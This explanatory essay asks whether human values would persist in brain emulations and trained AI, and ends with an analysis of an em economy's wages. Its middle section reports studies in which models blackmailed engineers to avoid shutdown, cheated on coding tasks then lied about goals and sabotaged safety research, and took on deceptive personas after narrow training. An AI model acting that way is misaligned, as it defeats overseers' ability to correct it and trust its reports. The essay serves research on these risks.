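# Would values inherited from humans make the future good after transformative AI or brain emulation?

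## What it would mean for future minds to inherit human values

Brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind as software. Researchers would scan a human brain, work out how its cells affect one another, and write a program that reproduces those workings closely enough to think and act as that person would. The program is called an emulation, or em. Nobody has made one of a human being, but the idea has drawn attention because of the worry that artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do most of the world's thinking while pursuing things that people do not want. An em would start with the same desires as the person it was copied from, so copies of people seem, at first glance, to be the safest minds to hand the future to.

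Several writers expect any such advantage to be fragile or brief. Katja Grace, who researches the long-run effects of AI, argues in the essay *The future of values* that competition and the editing of minds would probably undo it before long. The economist Robin Hanson has described an economy of copied minds, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has asked how much of what people care about would survive evolution among future minds. Their work raises the questions of how minds that start as faithful copies could come to want something else, and whether that would be bad.

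Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, raises the same puzzle because the leading AI systems learn from vast amounts of human writing and may pick up human aims from it. Inherited values are aims and motives that a later mind has because someone copied it from a human, trained it on human material or raised it among humans. Value drift is any change in what a person, a lineage or a society wants, whether or not anyone chose it.

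Much of the older discussion used the term "singularity". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses it to mean an intelligence explosion. A machine more intelligent than any person would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a successor more intelligent than itself, and the successor could do the same. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, reserves "singularity" for a quantity that becomes infinite in finite time, and uses "intelligence explosion" when intelligence merely rises fast and far beyond the human level. The chain of successors is what matters for values, because the first minds' values have to survive every redesign to reach later minds.

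### Where emulation and AI stand in 2026

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, whereas an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent something plausible. A true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

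By that standard, the field has got as far as mapping the wiring of a fruit fly. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presented a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map to date. Six months earlier, the startup Eon Systems had connected an existing model of about 140,000 fly neurons to a simulated body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. The company's chief executive posted that they had uploaded a fruit fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that the simulated body came with controllers that could already produce walking and grooming. A short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Eon Systems' own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), acknowledges that internal state, learning and hormonal changes are largely missing.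 This gap matters for a question about values because hunger, satiety and arousal are a large part of why a fly pursues one thing and ignores another.

Human brains are much further off. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, and as of the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, reviewers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Supercomputers can run networks the size of a human brain, but these are tests of scale and don't reproduce any particular person's brain. In November 2026, Stanford announced a planned "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people. Such imaging cannot pick out single neurons, so the twin would be a simulation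 in the sense above, and would model brains in general rather than any one person's.

AI systems trained on human writing, by contrast, are already in mass use, and they will probably keep their lead. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo from 2026, puts human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest and finds essentially no overlap with forecasters' dates for AI with general human ability. It also estimates that an early em would need about 20,000 top-end AI chips, costing around $40,000 an hour, so its work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as hiring the original person. The same chips could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Cheaper versions may follow if engineers can train a smaller network to imitate the em, though the memo could not usefully estimate the saving.

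If that ordering is right, trained AI will have reshaped the world before the first em starts up. Ems are still worth considering as the most favourable case, because an em takes its values from a person more directly than any trained system can. A reason to doubt that an em's values would last is therefore often a reason to doubt that a trained system's would. This inference can fail, because engineers might build an AI system to resist changes that a copied human brain would undergo easily.

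### What the word "values" covers

Chalmers uses "values", "very broadly construed", to cover goals, desires and preferences, and allows that the term may not apply to a mind different enough from ours. This broad sense is convenient, but it makes it easy to miss that one person's values can conflict with each other.

A surgeon who drinks craves whisky most evenings, which is a felt drive. He also has a considered aim, because after long thought he has decided that he wants to be a sober man who sees his children grow up. He holds a moral belief that operating with a hangover is wrong, and would hold it even if nobody could ever find out. From Monday to Friday he is in fact sober, largely because his hospital tests its staff. His weekday sobriety is a habit that an institution sustains, and it may owe very little to his craving, his aim or his belief.

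Suppose that someone emulates the surgeon perfectly. The em has his craving, resolution and belief, but not the hospital. If it worked for an employer that ran no tests, or for one that offered to delete the craving, it might behave quite unlike the surgeon within a month, without any error in the copying. Whether its values have drifted depends on which of the four we count as values. Any plan to "preserve human values" faces the same problem, since keeping the craving and keeping the resolution are different projects. Chalmers similarly observes that people desire some things that on reflection they would prefer not to desire, and that minds based on people are likely to inherit this flaw.

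### Three questions that come apart

Whether inherited values would make the future good depends on three questions. Do later minds inherit human values? Do those values last once owners can copy and edit the minds and set them to compete? If the values do last, is the outcome good?

Human values could reach future minds and last without making the future good. Suppose brain scanning had existed in 1750, and the first person to use it was a sugar planter who was fond of his children, honest in business and sincerely convinced that slavery was just. The scan is perfect, his copies' values never change, and after a few centuries the copies run most of the economy. Almost nobody today would call the result good. This could happen even if the planter's values were ordinary for his time and place, as long as one of them was terrible.

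If the copies had drifted and some had come to doubt slavery, losing the planter's values would have been an improvement. Chalmers raises a general form of this possibility by comparing the views of David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume thought that a mind could be highly intelligent and rational and still want anything at all. Kant thought that reason itself favours some values over others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, very intelligent successors might reject the values they inherited and be better for it. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. Most of the worry about drift also rests on a view closer to Hume's, that nothing steers values towards the good as they change.

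The answer also depends on what "good" means. Chalmers distinguishes what would be good by a person's own values from what would be good objectively, if anything is. If machines replaced humanity entirely, that would plausibly be bad in the first sense. There is a case that it would be good in the second, at least for someone who thinks that more intelligent and complex lives are worth more.

### Minds made from people and minds made from scratch

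Whether future minds would inherit human values, the first of the three questions, depends largely on how those minds are created. Chalmers calls a system human-based if it is an enhanced human or an emulation of one, and non-human-based if designers built it some other way. He expects human-based systems to share their sources' basic values but differ in less basic ones. For instance, an emulation that shares the common human wish to stay alive may come to care more than biological humans do about what happens to emulations. Making many copies of one person would magnify such differences, as would adjusting an emulation's values after it is created.

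Designers have to give values to an AI that isn't modelled on a human brain. Programmers have some control over those values if they write the system's goals directly. They have less if the system develops through learning or artificial evolution, because they can only reward or select for certain behaviour and hope that the right motives lie behind it. Chalmers finds evolution more worrying than learning, since creatures that evolved by out-reproducing others have no particular reason to defer to another species. Even a designer with full control would have to choose between goals that each carry a risk. A system that aims to fulfil human values might do so by changing what humans value, while one that values the same things as humans might compete with them for those things.

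The AI systems of 2026 fit this scheme poorly. Their architecture is nothing like a brain's, which makes them non-human-based, but humans produced nearly everything they learned from. They resemble the diary model on the scale of a civilisation, so it is unclear how much of the writers' motivation they acquired from the text.

Chalmers's preference for the human-based route is modest and rests on human self-interest, since people understand the faults of such minds and might themselves survive in emulated or enhanced form. He thinks moral considerations could favor either copying humans or creating an objectively better species. The 2026 memo gives reasons to doubt even the claim about safety. It lists "human values by construction" among the few properties that could set ems apart from AI, but argues that developers can see much further into a language model than into a copied brain, that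 they will have tested the model far more, and that a trustworthy person may not stay trustworthy in circumstances as strange as an em's. Familiarity with human faults is still an advantage, but probably a smaller one than it first seems, because it comes from humans who age, cannot duplicate themselves and live among rough equals.

Values inherited by either route may not last. A system that wants its successors to share its values may have to build a more powerful system in an emergency, without time to get the values right. The redesign may also have effects that no one foresaw.

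### How a human start could wear off

Grace argues in her essay that humans may well lose control of the future, even though they control everything today, including who is born and what gets built. The obvious danger is the sudden arrival of a very powerful AI with alien aims. A slower danger is a new labouring class of artificial geniuses with odd priorities, who gradually gain influence until they can do something their employers never wanted.

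Emulation is the best case she can find for human values surviving far into an age of artificial minds, and she expects even that to be short-lived. Ems would probably live in a competitive world, where people have both the means and the motive to alter an em so that it does more useful work. That work would usually benefit somebody else, and many of the changes that make an em more useful to others are changes to what it wants. Hutter adds that copying and modifying minds should be very easy in a virtual society from the start, long before any singularity, which is a reason to expect such changes early.

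The essay extends the problem from machines to biological humans, because drugs, genetic technology and plain behavioural tricks could alter their values too. Grace gives two reasons why values might not hold steady even if parents could choose children who take after them. First, even if every parent chose a perfect match, some kinds of people would have more children than others, so the mix would shift. Second, parents may not want a perfect match. If they prefer children with a stronger work ethic than their own, for example, values could change very fast. Until now each generation has been genetically much like the last, and these technologies could remove that safeguard.

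A value can lose influence over a person's behavior even if the person still holds it. Grace imagines someone whose selfishness and altruism are equally strong. Other people, whether selfish or kind, have reason to make altruism easier for that person, and better-designed institutions could permanently tip the balance toward it.

Grace describes how an em's values could change but not how quickly, so the essay cannot show that they would be lost in ten years rather than ten thousand. The argument about editing also depends on who is allowed to edit an em's mind. A law giving each em control over its own mind would slow the change, although an em that could not pay for its computing might agree to many edits. Grace also remarks that if history continues as it has, our distant descendants will seem as strange to us as we would to our distant ancestors. Drift among ems would therefore count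 against emulation in particular only if it were faster than this or worse in kind.

Grace's essay leaves readers with the question of which kinds of values are likely to gain influence and which are likely to lose it. Grace suggests some candidates, including selfish values, long-term values, values fixed by biology, and "far mode" values, the idealistic ones that people voice when they think about distant things in the abstract. Danaher argues in *Axiological Futurism* that the future of values deserves this kind of systematic study, with its own methods. The question matters because human motives are mixed, so a future could drop half of what people care about while everything left in it was recognisably human. An employer that could edit the surgeon's em might keep the ambition and the steady hands but remove both the craving for whisky and the desire to spend evenings with the children,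 because those evenings take up working time.

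## How human values pass to emulations and to trained AI systems

The way the surgeon's em was made would determine which of his motives it had before an employer edited it. Emulation copies the mechanisms that produce one person's wants. Today's AI systems acquired human values less directly, from what people wrote and from trainers who rewarded some answers and discouraged others.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

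In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson told the journalist John Horgan that emulating a brain is like moving an old program onto a new computer. A programmer could watch the old program, guess how it works and write a new one that behaves the same way. Or the programmer could write an emulator, which makes the new computer look like the old one, and run the original program unchanged. The second method works even if nobody understands the program. Hanson thinks emulating a brain would require cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals.

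Brain emulation, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe it, begins while the brain's owner is alive. Researchers record the activity of as many neurons as they can, to provide data for fitting and checking the model. After death, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every cell through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. Modellers then give each cell equations suited to its type, set the strengths of the connections and add rules for how those strengths change with experience. Finally, they connect the running model to a simulated or robotic body and compare its behaviour with the original's.

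The people copying the surgeon's brain don't have to find his love of his children, and wouldn't know where to look for it. If the cells and connections are right, that love will show up in what the em does, much as an old program's bugs show up when it runs on an emulator. When Horgan asked where the desires of artificial minds would come from, Hanson replied that programmers can write desires into ordinary software, but that ems would inherit theirs from "the spaghetti code that evolution gave humans". Spaghetti code is software so tangled that changing one part may break another. Ems would therefore keep roughly the whole human range of desires, including those that were no longer useful, such as a desire for food in an em with no stomach. Engineers could not easily copy the surgeon without also copying his desire for whisky.

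Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, assume that an em would start with the original person's memories, personality and "internal value system", which is why they care so much about whom to copy first. That assumption is reasonable for a perfect copy, which the first ems probably would not be.

### What could change on the first day

Electron microscopes show a brain's wiring well but reveal little about which signalling chemicals a cell releases, which receptors it carries or where its ion channels sit. These details determine how strong a connection is and how easily a cell fires. Recordings from the living brain could supply some of them, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recordings of whole mammalian brains to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future, so modellers would have to infer much of the chemistry from structure.

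As with the virtual fly, the missing details matter for values. Mood and wanting depend heavily on neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole populations of cells respond. Biologists know of hundreds of these signals but have sensors for only a small fraction. If the surgeon's em had perfect wiring but a slightly overactive dopamine system, it could name his children and explain his decision to stay sober in his own words, yet act quite differently from him. Similarly, some patients who take dopamine-boosting drugs for Parkinson's disease start to gamble compulsively, although they remember their lives well and may never have cared for gambling before.

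The first interview would probably reveal a missing memory, but a weakened attachment might go unnoticed for months, even by the em. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests of behaviour in a body and of responses to deliberate disturbances, as well as predictions of brain activity. For example, testers might offer the surgeon's em a drink on a bad evening instead of asking for its views on drink.

Even a perfect brain scan would leave out the body. Hunger, fear, fatigue and sexual desire depend partly on hormones and on signals from the organs, so an emulation would need simulated versions of both, and its engineers would have to choose the levels. Those choices would shape some of its motives from the first day. For example, if a surgeon's caution while operating came partly from a racing heart, an emulation of that surgeon with a calmer simulated body might take more risks.

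Running faster could change the em's behaviour without changing any of its desires. If it ran at a hundred times human speed, a three-hour evening with the surgeon's children would last twelve and a half days for it, and a child who paused for two seconds before answering would keep it waiting for more than three minutes. The em might stop visiting them for this reason, even if it loved them exactly as he did.

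None of this suggests that an em would have alien values. Engineers could keep adjusting it until people who knew the surgeon were satisfied, and the remaining errors might be no worse than the effects of illness or medication. (How much small errors matter over the long run is a later question.) But Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, argues in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that getting ems to run would be slow and difficult even with a good scan, especially if engineers wanted to avoid dangerous lasting changes to personality.

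### What text can carry

Training a language model begins with a very different kind of copying, called pretraining. A program shows the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts its internal numbers so that it better predicts what comes next. Good predictions require some grasp of what writers want, because a writer's aim, such as winning someone's love or demanding a ransom, affects what they write next. The model can therefore learn a great deal about human motives.

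A language model learns the motives of all the people whose writing it is trained on, and of the characters they invented. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, in *Incoherent Values?* (2026), describe a line of research according to which pretraining gives a model many possible personas, and a conversation leads it to take up one of them. If so, a model fresh from pretraining is more like a collection of characters than a single one, and it makes little sense to ask what it values overall.

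People never write down much of what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports that an AI agent chose better on a person's behalf when it worked from their past choices than when it worked from their written instructions, apparently because people had trouble putting their preferences into words. Many also misjudged which method would work better for them. These people were trying to describe their preferences and had their own payment at stake. Most of the text in a training set was written for other purposes, so it is presumably an even worse record of what people want.

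Innate drives are a harder case, because even a perfect description of a drive is not itself a drive. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes distinguishes learning about the world from learning to want things. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gives someone a new belief without changing their desires. But someone who tries a new activity and enjoys it gains a desire, because an innate reward in the brain marked the experience as good. Human writing records the desires people gain this way, but it doesn't contain the reward that produced them.

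An AI trained on human text may see many descriptions of compassion, but it lacks the built-in detectors that Byrnes thinks help people develop it. In his account, the human brainstem crudely detects faces, voices and certain kinds of touch. These signals indicate that a person is present, and the brain uses the occasion to learn what other people's feelings look like. The learned response still works when nobody is there, so people can care about the suffering of strangers they will never meet. The brain updates this response only when people are present, so it doesn't fade through disuse.

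This is a hypothesis about neuroscience, and Byrnes developed it with future brain-like AI in mind. A language model can behave compassionately without any such circuit by doing what a compassionate character would do. The difference would matter mainly in situations unlike anything in its training text, where a person would still feel the drive but the model would have to extrapolate what the character would do.

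### Training towards a character

In the second stage, developers pick a character, usually a helpful and honest assistant, and train the model to play it. They show the model examples of good answers, have people or other models rate its replies, and train it to give more replies like the highly rated ones. This stage passes on the values of far fewer people, those who wrote the guidelines or rated the replies. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) cites evidence that mainstream models express a narrow set of values, aligned with those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations.

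How deeply training shapes a model's character seems to depend on the method. In earlier tests, models from several companies were placed in fictional dilemmas and sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues responded to these tests in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). According to the summary in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026), they found that standard training on chats did not carry over reliably to new kinds of situation, while training on documents written for the purpose improved behaviour both in chats and in tasks where the model acted on its own. The same review describes work by Tice and colleagues, who added documents about AI behaviour to the pretraining text and found that models adopted the position the documents described. This suggests that pretraining can shape character too, and that part of what models inherit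 comes from what people write about AI.

Ratings reward answers that people like, so a model trained on ratings may learn to avoid answers that are good but unwelcome.

### Do the models have stable values?

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of avoidance by having 20 models from ten companies choose one task from each of several pairs and start on it. Having them start the task matters because models, like people, often say they prefer one thing and choose another, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes.

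All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would displease the person asking. The effect was 310 points on a chess-style rating scale, which means a model would choose an otherwise identical question over one of these about 86% of the time. Models also tended to choose the shorter version of dull tasks, such as alphabetizing words, more often than the shorter version of creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. Wang and colleagues argue that the goals of training don't easily explain preferences like this one, since developers often reward models for doing dull work. The training text might explain it, because people have written a lot about how boring such work is, but the experiment can't show whether it does.

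A model's choices can be stable without reflecting coherent values. Ajayi and colleagues tested coherence with 100 "ladders", each made up of seven statements describing the same good thing in increasingly strong forms. They had models choose between each rung and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair, and recorded how often the models preferred the rung. To be coherent, a model must prefer each rung to a given unrelated statement at least as often as it prefers the rung below. A model that picks the fourth rung 50% of the time and the better fifth rung only 48% of the time fails the test.

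Across 16 versions of models, an average of 59.5% of these sequences kept the right order. When Ajayi and colleagues asked for a comparison of two rungs of the same ladder, the models chose the higher one 97.3% of the time, but a better rung didn't reliably count for more when weighed against something else.

A model that had only been pretrained scored lowest, at 10.1%, while a fully trained model from the same family scored 79.5%. This fits the idea that a model learns many characters in pretraining and later training selects one, although the researchers had to measure the pretrained model differently, which may account for part of the gap. A model can also pass the test by giving the same answer on every rung, because its success rate never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, but its answers varied notably little between rungs, which may explain part of its lead.

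The results by topic are more informative than the averages. Without time to reason, models kept the order in 68% of cases about life and species, but in only 38% of those about personal freedom and 40% of those about religion. Reasoning raised the first figure to 89% and barely changed the others. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be accurately reproducing contradictions in their training data, since people disagree much more about religion than about whether species should survive. If that's right, disagreements between people have become inconsistencies within a single model. The surgeon's conflicting desires for whisky and sobriety, by contrast, were both his own from the start.

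No humans took this test, so nobody knows whether 59.5% is low by human standards. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) notes that people are inconsistent too, and that what matters is whether models are more so. The two experiments also gave different results on whether more capable models are more consistent. Wang and colleagues found fewer circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) in more capable models, while Ajayi and colleagues found that the full-sized GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. Both results could be right, since a model could avoid circular preferences among separate options and still respond erratically to larger amounts of the same thing.

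### Do they match human values?

Coherent values could still be very unlike ours. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. They compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, using a scale of ten values that include power, security, pleasure-seeking and concern for others. The two most dissimilar countries are 0.484 apart on the study's measure, and most models are further than that from even the country they most resemble.

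About 92% of the gap comes from a difference in average answers, and the rest from a difference in spread. Zhang and colleagues also stress how little the models' answers vary. Of the 21 models they examined closely, 11 varied less than the most uniform national group. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model's spread comes from questioning one system many times, while a country's comes from questioning many people, and one person would also vary less than a nation. The difference in averages is harder to dismiss, though some of it may arise because the models answered specially designed scenarios while the people answered a survey.

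It is less clear which way the models lean. Many of the leading models in the study are closest to the rarest of five human types, which strongly values novelty, power and independence. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) seems to find the opposite. Compared with the morals that people drew from stories, GPT-4o's overstated security and kindness to others and understated power, achievement and pleasure. This result comes from a single model and a task that invites morally uplifting answers, but it is what we would expect if models learned more from what people praise than from what people pursue.

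### When narrow training spreads

Later training can also bring out one of the worse characters a model can play. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write computer code with security holes, and it started to misbehave on questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines it as bad behaviour that training causes outside the subject of the training data, excluding mere loss of ability.

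In a talk called *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans, one of the researchers, describes what happened when the team varied the training data. Secure code did not cause misalignment, and insecure code caused almost none if the user had asked for it and given a reason. Flawed code alone was evidently not enough to cause it. The model seems to have picked up the character of someone who would secretly put a security hole in the work of a person who trusted them.

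Research on the inner workings of models supports this reading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) recounts how researchers found a pattern of internal activity, linked to a "toxic persona", that predicts the misbehaviour better than any other pattern they found. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans says that a model sometimes stated outright that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". Learning to cheat can lead to wider misbehaviour in the same way. CyberScoop reported in November 2025 that after Anthropic's researchers let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks, it also lied about its goals and sabotaged safety research.

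Developers can't rely on reading training data to spot what is dangerous. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that data which looks harmless to an automated monitor can still make a small model misaligned. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026) that what a model learns from a set of examples can also depend on the other examples around them. How often models misbehave varies a good deal with the data, the model and the training method, so a rate from one experiment shouldn't be applied to another.

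Narrow training in good conduct may also make a model better in general, a possibility Zershaaneh Qureshi mentions in summarising the interview with Evans. Models learn about both villains and heroes from human writing, and fairly small amounts of later training can affect which of them a model resembles. By contrast, a programmer who spent a month writing bad code for a dishonest employer would rarely become a different person, because drives, relationships and a long history keep human character stable.

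### Writing the drives into the machine

Byrnes would like to build some of those drives into AI directly. His proposal is for "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical AI with general human abilities that learns the way he thinks the brain does. Its reward function, a piece of code that marks experiences as good or bad, would shape its goals as pain and hunger shape people's. Programmers could write this function however they liked.

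In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes would start from two human drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend thinks well of you, and over the years it grows into pride and a wish to live up to one's own standards. Each drive also has a hostile version, which makes people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to provoke them. Byrnes would leave out the hostile versions, along with bloodlust, status-seeking and teenage angst.

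Sympathy alone would be dangerous in a powerful AI, which might strap everyone to tables and drug them into bliss. A desire for admiration alone would be no better, since the AI could satisfy it by brainwashing people. Byrnes hopes that pride in being honest and in respecting other people's wishes would restrain both motives. His favorite version is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", an AI that hates being confused, learns to take pride in working things out, and tells people what it has found whether or not they want to hear it. He expects this plan to fail, but prefers it because the alternatives look worse to him.

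Leaving out the nasty drives may be hard. Byrnes thinks that sympathy involves briefly simulating another person's feelings, and a mind that lacked some major emotion might simulate them badly. He allows that an AI may need a little spite, perhaps only during training. This is the same problem as Hanson's spaghetti code. Programmers would also have to connect the drives to the AI's own concepts of human emotions, and Byrnes knows of no complete account of those emotions that they could use.

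Another difficulty is deciding when an AI's desires should stop adjusting to its reward function. According to *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, if they keep adjusting, they will eventually fit the function's mistakes too. For instance, an AI rewarded by praise may find ways to force people to praise it. If the adjusting stops, the AI keeps desires based on an old understanding of the world, and these may no longer mean much once that understanding changes. Byrnes has no general solution. The human brain partly solves the problem by learning compassion only when people are present, which suggests that the timing of the learning may matter as much as the drive.

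### If humans can do it, can human-like AI?

Byrnes supports his approach by arguing that if humans can do things that lead to a good future, then sufficiently human-like AI probably can too. If humans can't, he argues, we are doomed whatever we try.

The second half is sound. Even if a mind quite unlike ours could succeed where we would fail, humans would have to build it, so building it would be one of the things humans can do that lead to a good future.

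The first half shows only that something is possible, which tells us little about how likely it is. Byrnes notes that some humans are helping with the problem of AI while others are making it worse, and he plans to study how differences in innate drives produce different personalities. This plan is sensible, and by making it he concedes that being human-like isn't enough.

The argument's premise is also about billions of humans of roughly comparable power who argue, bargain and catch each other lying, but the AI in its conclusion could be a single system far stronger than everyone else. Byrnes worries about this, and debates with himself whether honesty depends on some small chance of getting caught. On the pessimistic side, he argues that it does, and that a superintelligent AI would face no such chance. On the optimistic side, he replies that people take pride in being honest even in private,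 and cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Lee is only one example, and a disputed one. Byrnes ends up thinking that some motives would survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of setup.

The argument also requires AI that is "sufficiently" human-like, and Byrnes's own design deliberately departs from the human example. Every drive he removes, and every difference in body, culture and speed, makes past human behavior a poorer guide to what the AI would do. An em would be much more human-like, so the argument supports emulation more strongly than it supports the proposal it was meant to defend. Byrnes could answer that he is planning for a world in which brain-like AI arrives before brain scanning, and that ems would face the same problem of power. Even so, the argument gives him a reason to look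 for good designs near the human one, but little help in deciding how far to trust such a design.

### What each route carries more faithfully

Emulation is better than training at passing on motives that nobody writes down. A good copy of the surgeon would keep his attachment to his own children and the unresolved conflict between that attachment and his desire for whisky. Errors are most likely in copying the brain chemistry that sets how strongly he feels each of these.

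A language model inherits more of what people say and argue about than an emulation does. Its training text includes more reasons not to operate with a hangover than any surgeon has read, from more traditions than one person could remember. It can describe a craving in detail because that text includes thousands of memoirs by drinkers, but there is little reason to think that training on such descriptions produces the craving itself. How firmly it holds any of the values it can describe depends on later training, and the experiments on emergent misalignment show that the effects of that training are easy to disturb. Byrnes's design would fall between an emulation and a language model, with human-like drives but not the loves and loyalties of any particular person.

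Emulation copies human values more faithfully than training does, but it also copies more of the traits people would rather leave behind. An em of the surgeon would still hold his old grudge against a colleague. A language model would be able to explain very well why grudges are a mistake, though it might or might not act on that explanation.

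## How an economy of copied minds would select and edit human motives

A grudge would cost the surgeon's em very little, but an em has to pay for the computer it runs on, so any motive that uses up working time costs it money. How much of its human character an em could afford to keep would therefore depend on what it earned.

### Why pay would fall to the cost of computing

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an em who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't much care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to fund a copy of her. She might well agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. The copy would already know contract law, so it could start earning at once, and it could even borrow the money for its hardware and repay the loan out of its wages. By this reasoning she should keep agreeing to copies until a contract lawyer's pay falls to the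 least she would want a copy to live on. Even if most ems rejected this reasoning, a few who accepted it could bring down everyone's wages, unless they were so few that they could conspire to keep pay high.

Suppose that running one em costs $1 an hour in rented hardware, and that the first em lawyer earns $50 an hour. A copy of her would clear almost $49 an hour, so lenders are glad to fund copies. Each new copy competes with the rest and pushes pay down. If pay halves whenever the number of lawyers doubles, then once there are fifty times as many lawyers, each em earns $1 an hour and spends all of it on hardware. The copying stops because nobody gains from another copy. This is a subsistence wage, which just covers the cost of staying in existence.

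In practice the wage would include a little more than hardware. As Hanson told Gizmodo, it must also cover each copy's share of the cost of training, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job. Per hour of work, this gives:

wage = hardware + (training cost ÷ hours worked by all the copies) + extra needed to attract a competitor

If training a lawyer costs $1 million, and 10,000 copies each work 10,000 hours, training adds one cent to the hourly wage. If the world needs only ten such lawyers, training adds $10 an hour. Rare specialists would therefore earn more, but most of the difference would go to whoever paid for the training.

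The example also assumes that factories can always supply more hardware at the same price. In Shulman's (2010) *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, demand from new copies bids up the price of computing until it meets the falling wage. The two might meet at $5 instead of $1, but the em would still have nothing left over.

The economist Bryan Caplan agrees with Hanson about wages, though he rejects much of the rest of Hanson's picture. He wrote on Econlib that intelligent machines would earn only enough to subsist, while humans would continue to consume far more than they need to survive. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies similar reasoning to the pay of humans who compete with AI. Technological progress could hold wages up for a while by making labour more productive, but progress will probably slow eventually, and land and energy will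 still be scarce.

Caplan does dispute how fast an em economy would grow. Hanson expects it to double in size about once a month, because factories could in effect manufacture workers. Caplan would be amazed if it even doubled today's growth rate, because he expects zoning, regulation and shortages of key resources to hold it back. If he is right, wages might take decades to fall, and governments would have time to respond. Hanson accepts that minimum wage laws could keep pay up. Shulman worries that regulation would be expensive, and that a country that restrained its ems could quickly fall behind one that didn't.

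Once pay has reached subsistence, small differences in productivity can decide which ems keep running. Suppose every em in a trade earns $1 an hour and pays $1 an hour for its hardware. A new lineage (an em and its copies) then gets 10% more done in the same time. Its members earn $1.10 and keep ten cents, so investors fund only copies of them. The extra labour pushes the price of an ordinary hour's work down towards 91 cents, where the new lineage breaks even and everyone else loses nine cents an hour. The new lineage could also offer $1.05 an hour for hardware, which its rivals can't afford. An em 10% less productive than the best would therefore lose its computer, whereas a human worker in that position today usually earns somewhat less and lives on it.

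High wages protect motives that earn nothing, and on low pay ems would lose that protection even if nobody objected to their loving their children. Suppose the surgeon's em earns $50 an hour and spends one hour in ten with his children. Over ten hours it earns $450 and costs $10 to run, so it can easily afford the visits. At $1 an hour it earns $9 and still costs $10. It can then keep up the visits only if they make its other nine hours about 11% more productive, or if its competitors need just as much time off.

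An em could escape by slowing down, because its running cost is roughly proportional to its speed. At a thousandth of normal speed, the surgeon's em would cost a tenth of a cent an hour, which modest savings might cover indefinitely. It would keep its values, but it would experience only a week every twenty years and have very little influence.

### Whom employers would copy

Hanson says wages could stop falling either when no capable em thinks copies are worth making at the going rate, or when ems can't cover their living costs on less. Few people who would make productive ems today would accept subsistence pay, so wages would stop falling well above the cost of hardware if values stayed the same, but Hanson doesn't expect them to. Each time pay fell, only ems willing to make copies at the lower rate would continue, and before long most ems would be copies of the few who value life even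 when it is hard. Investors would speed this up by lending to capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, who are the most likely to repay.

The population's values would change even if no em changed its mind, because some people would have billions of copies and others would have none. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, gives an example in his Slate Star Codex *Book Review* of Hanson's later book on the em economy. A company with a thousand openings for programmers would find one very able and hard-working programmer and copy her a thousand times. Hanson expects most ems to descend from between a few hundred and a thousand people. In a population of eight billion, a personality found in one person in a million would still supply 8,000 candidates, so employers could fill the economy with a very rare type of person without editing any minds.

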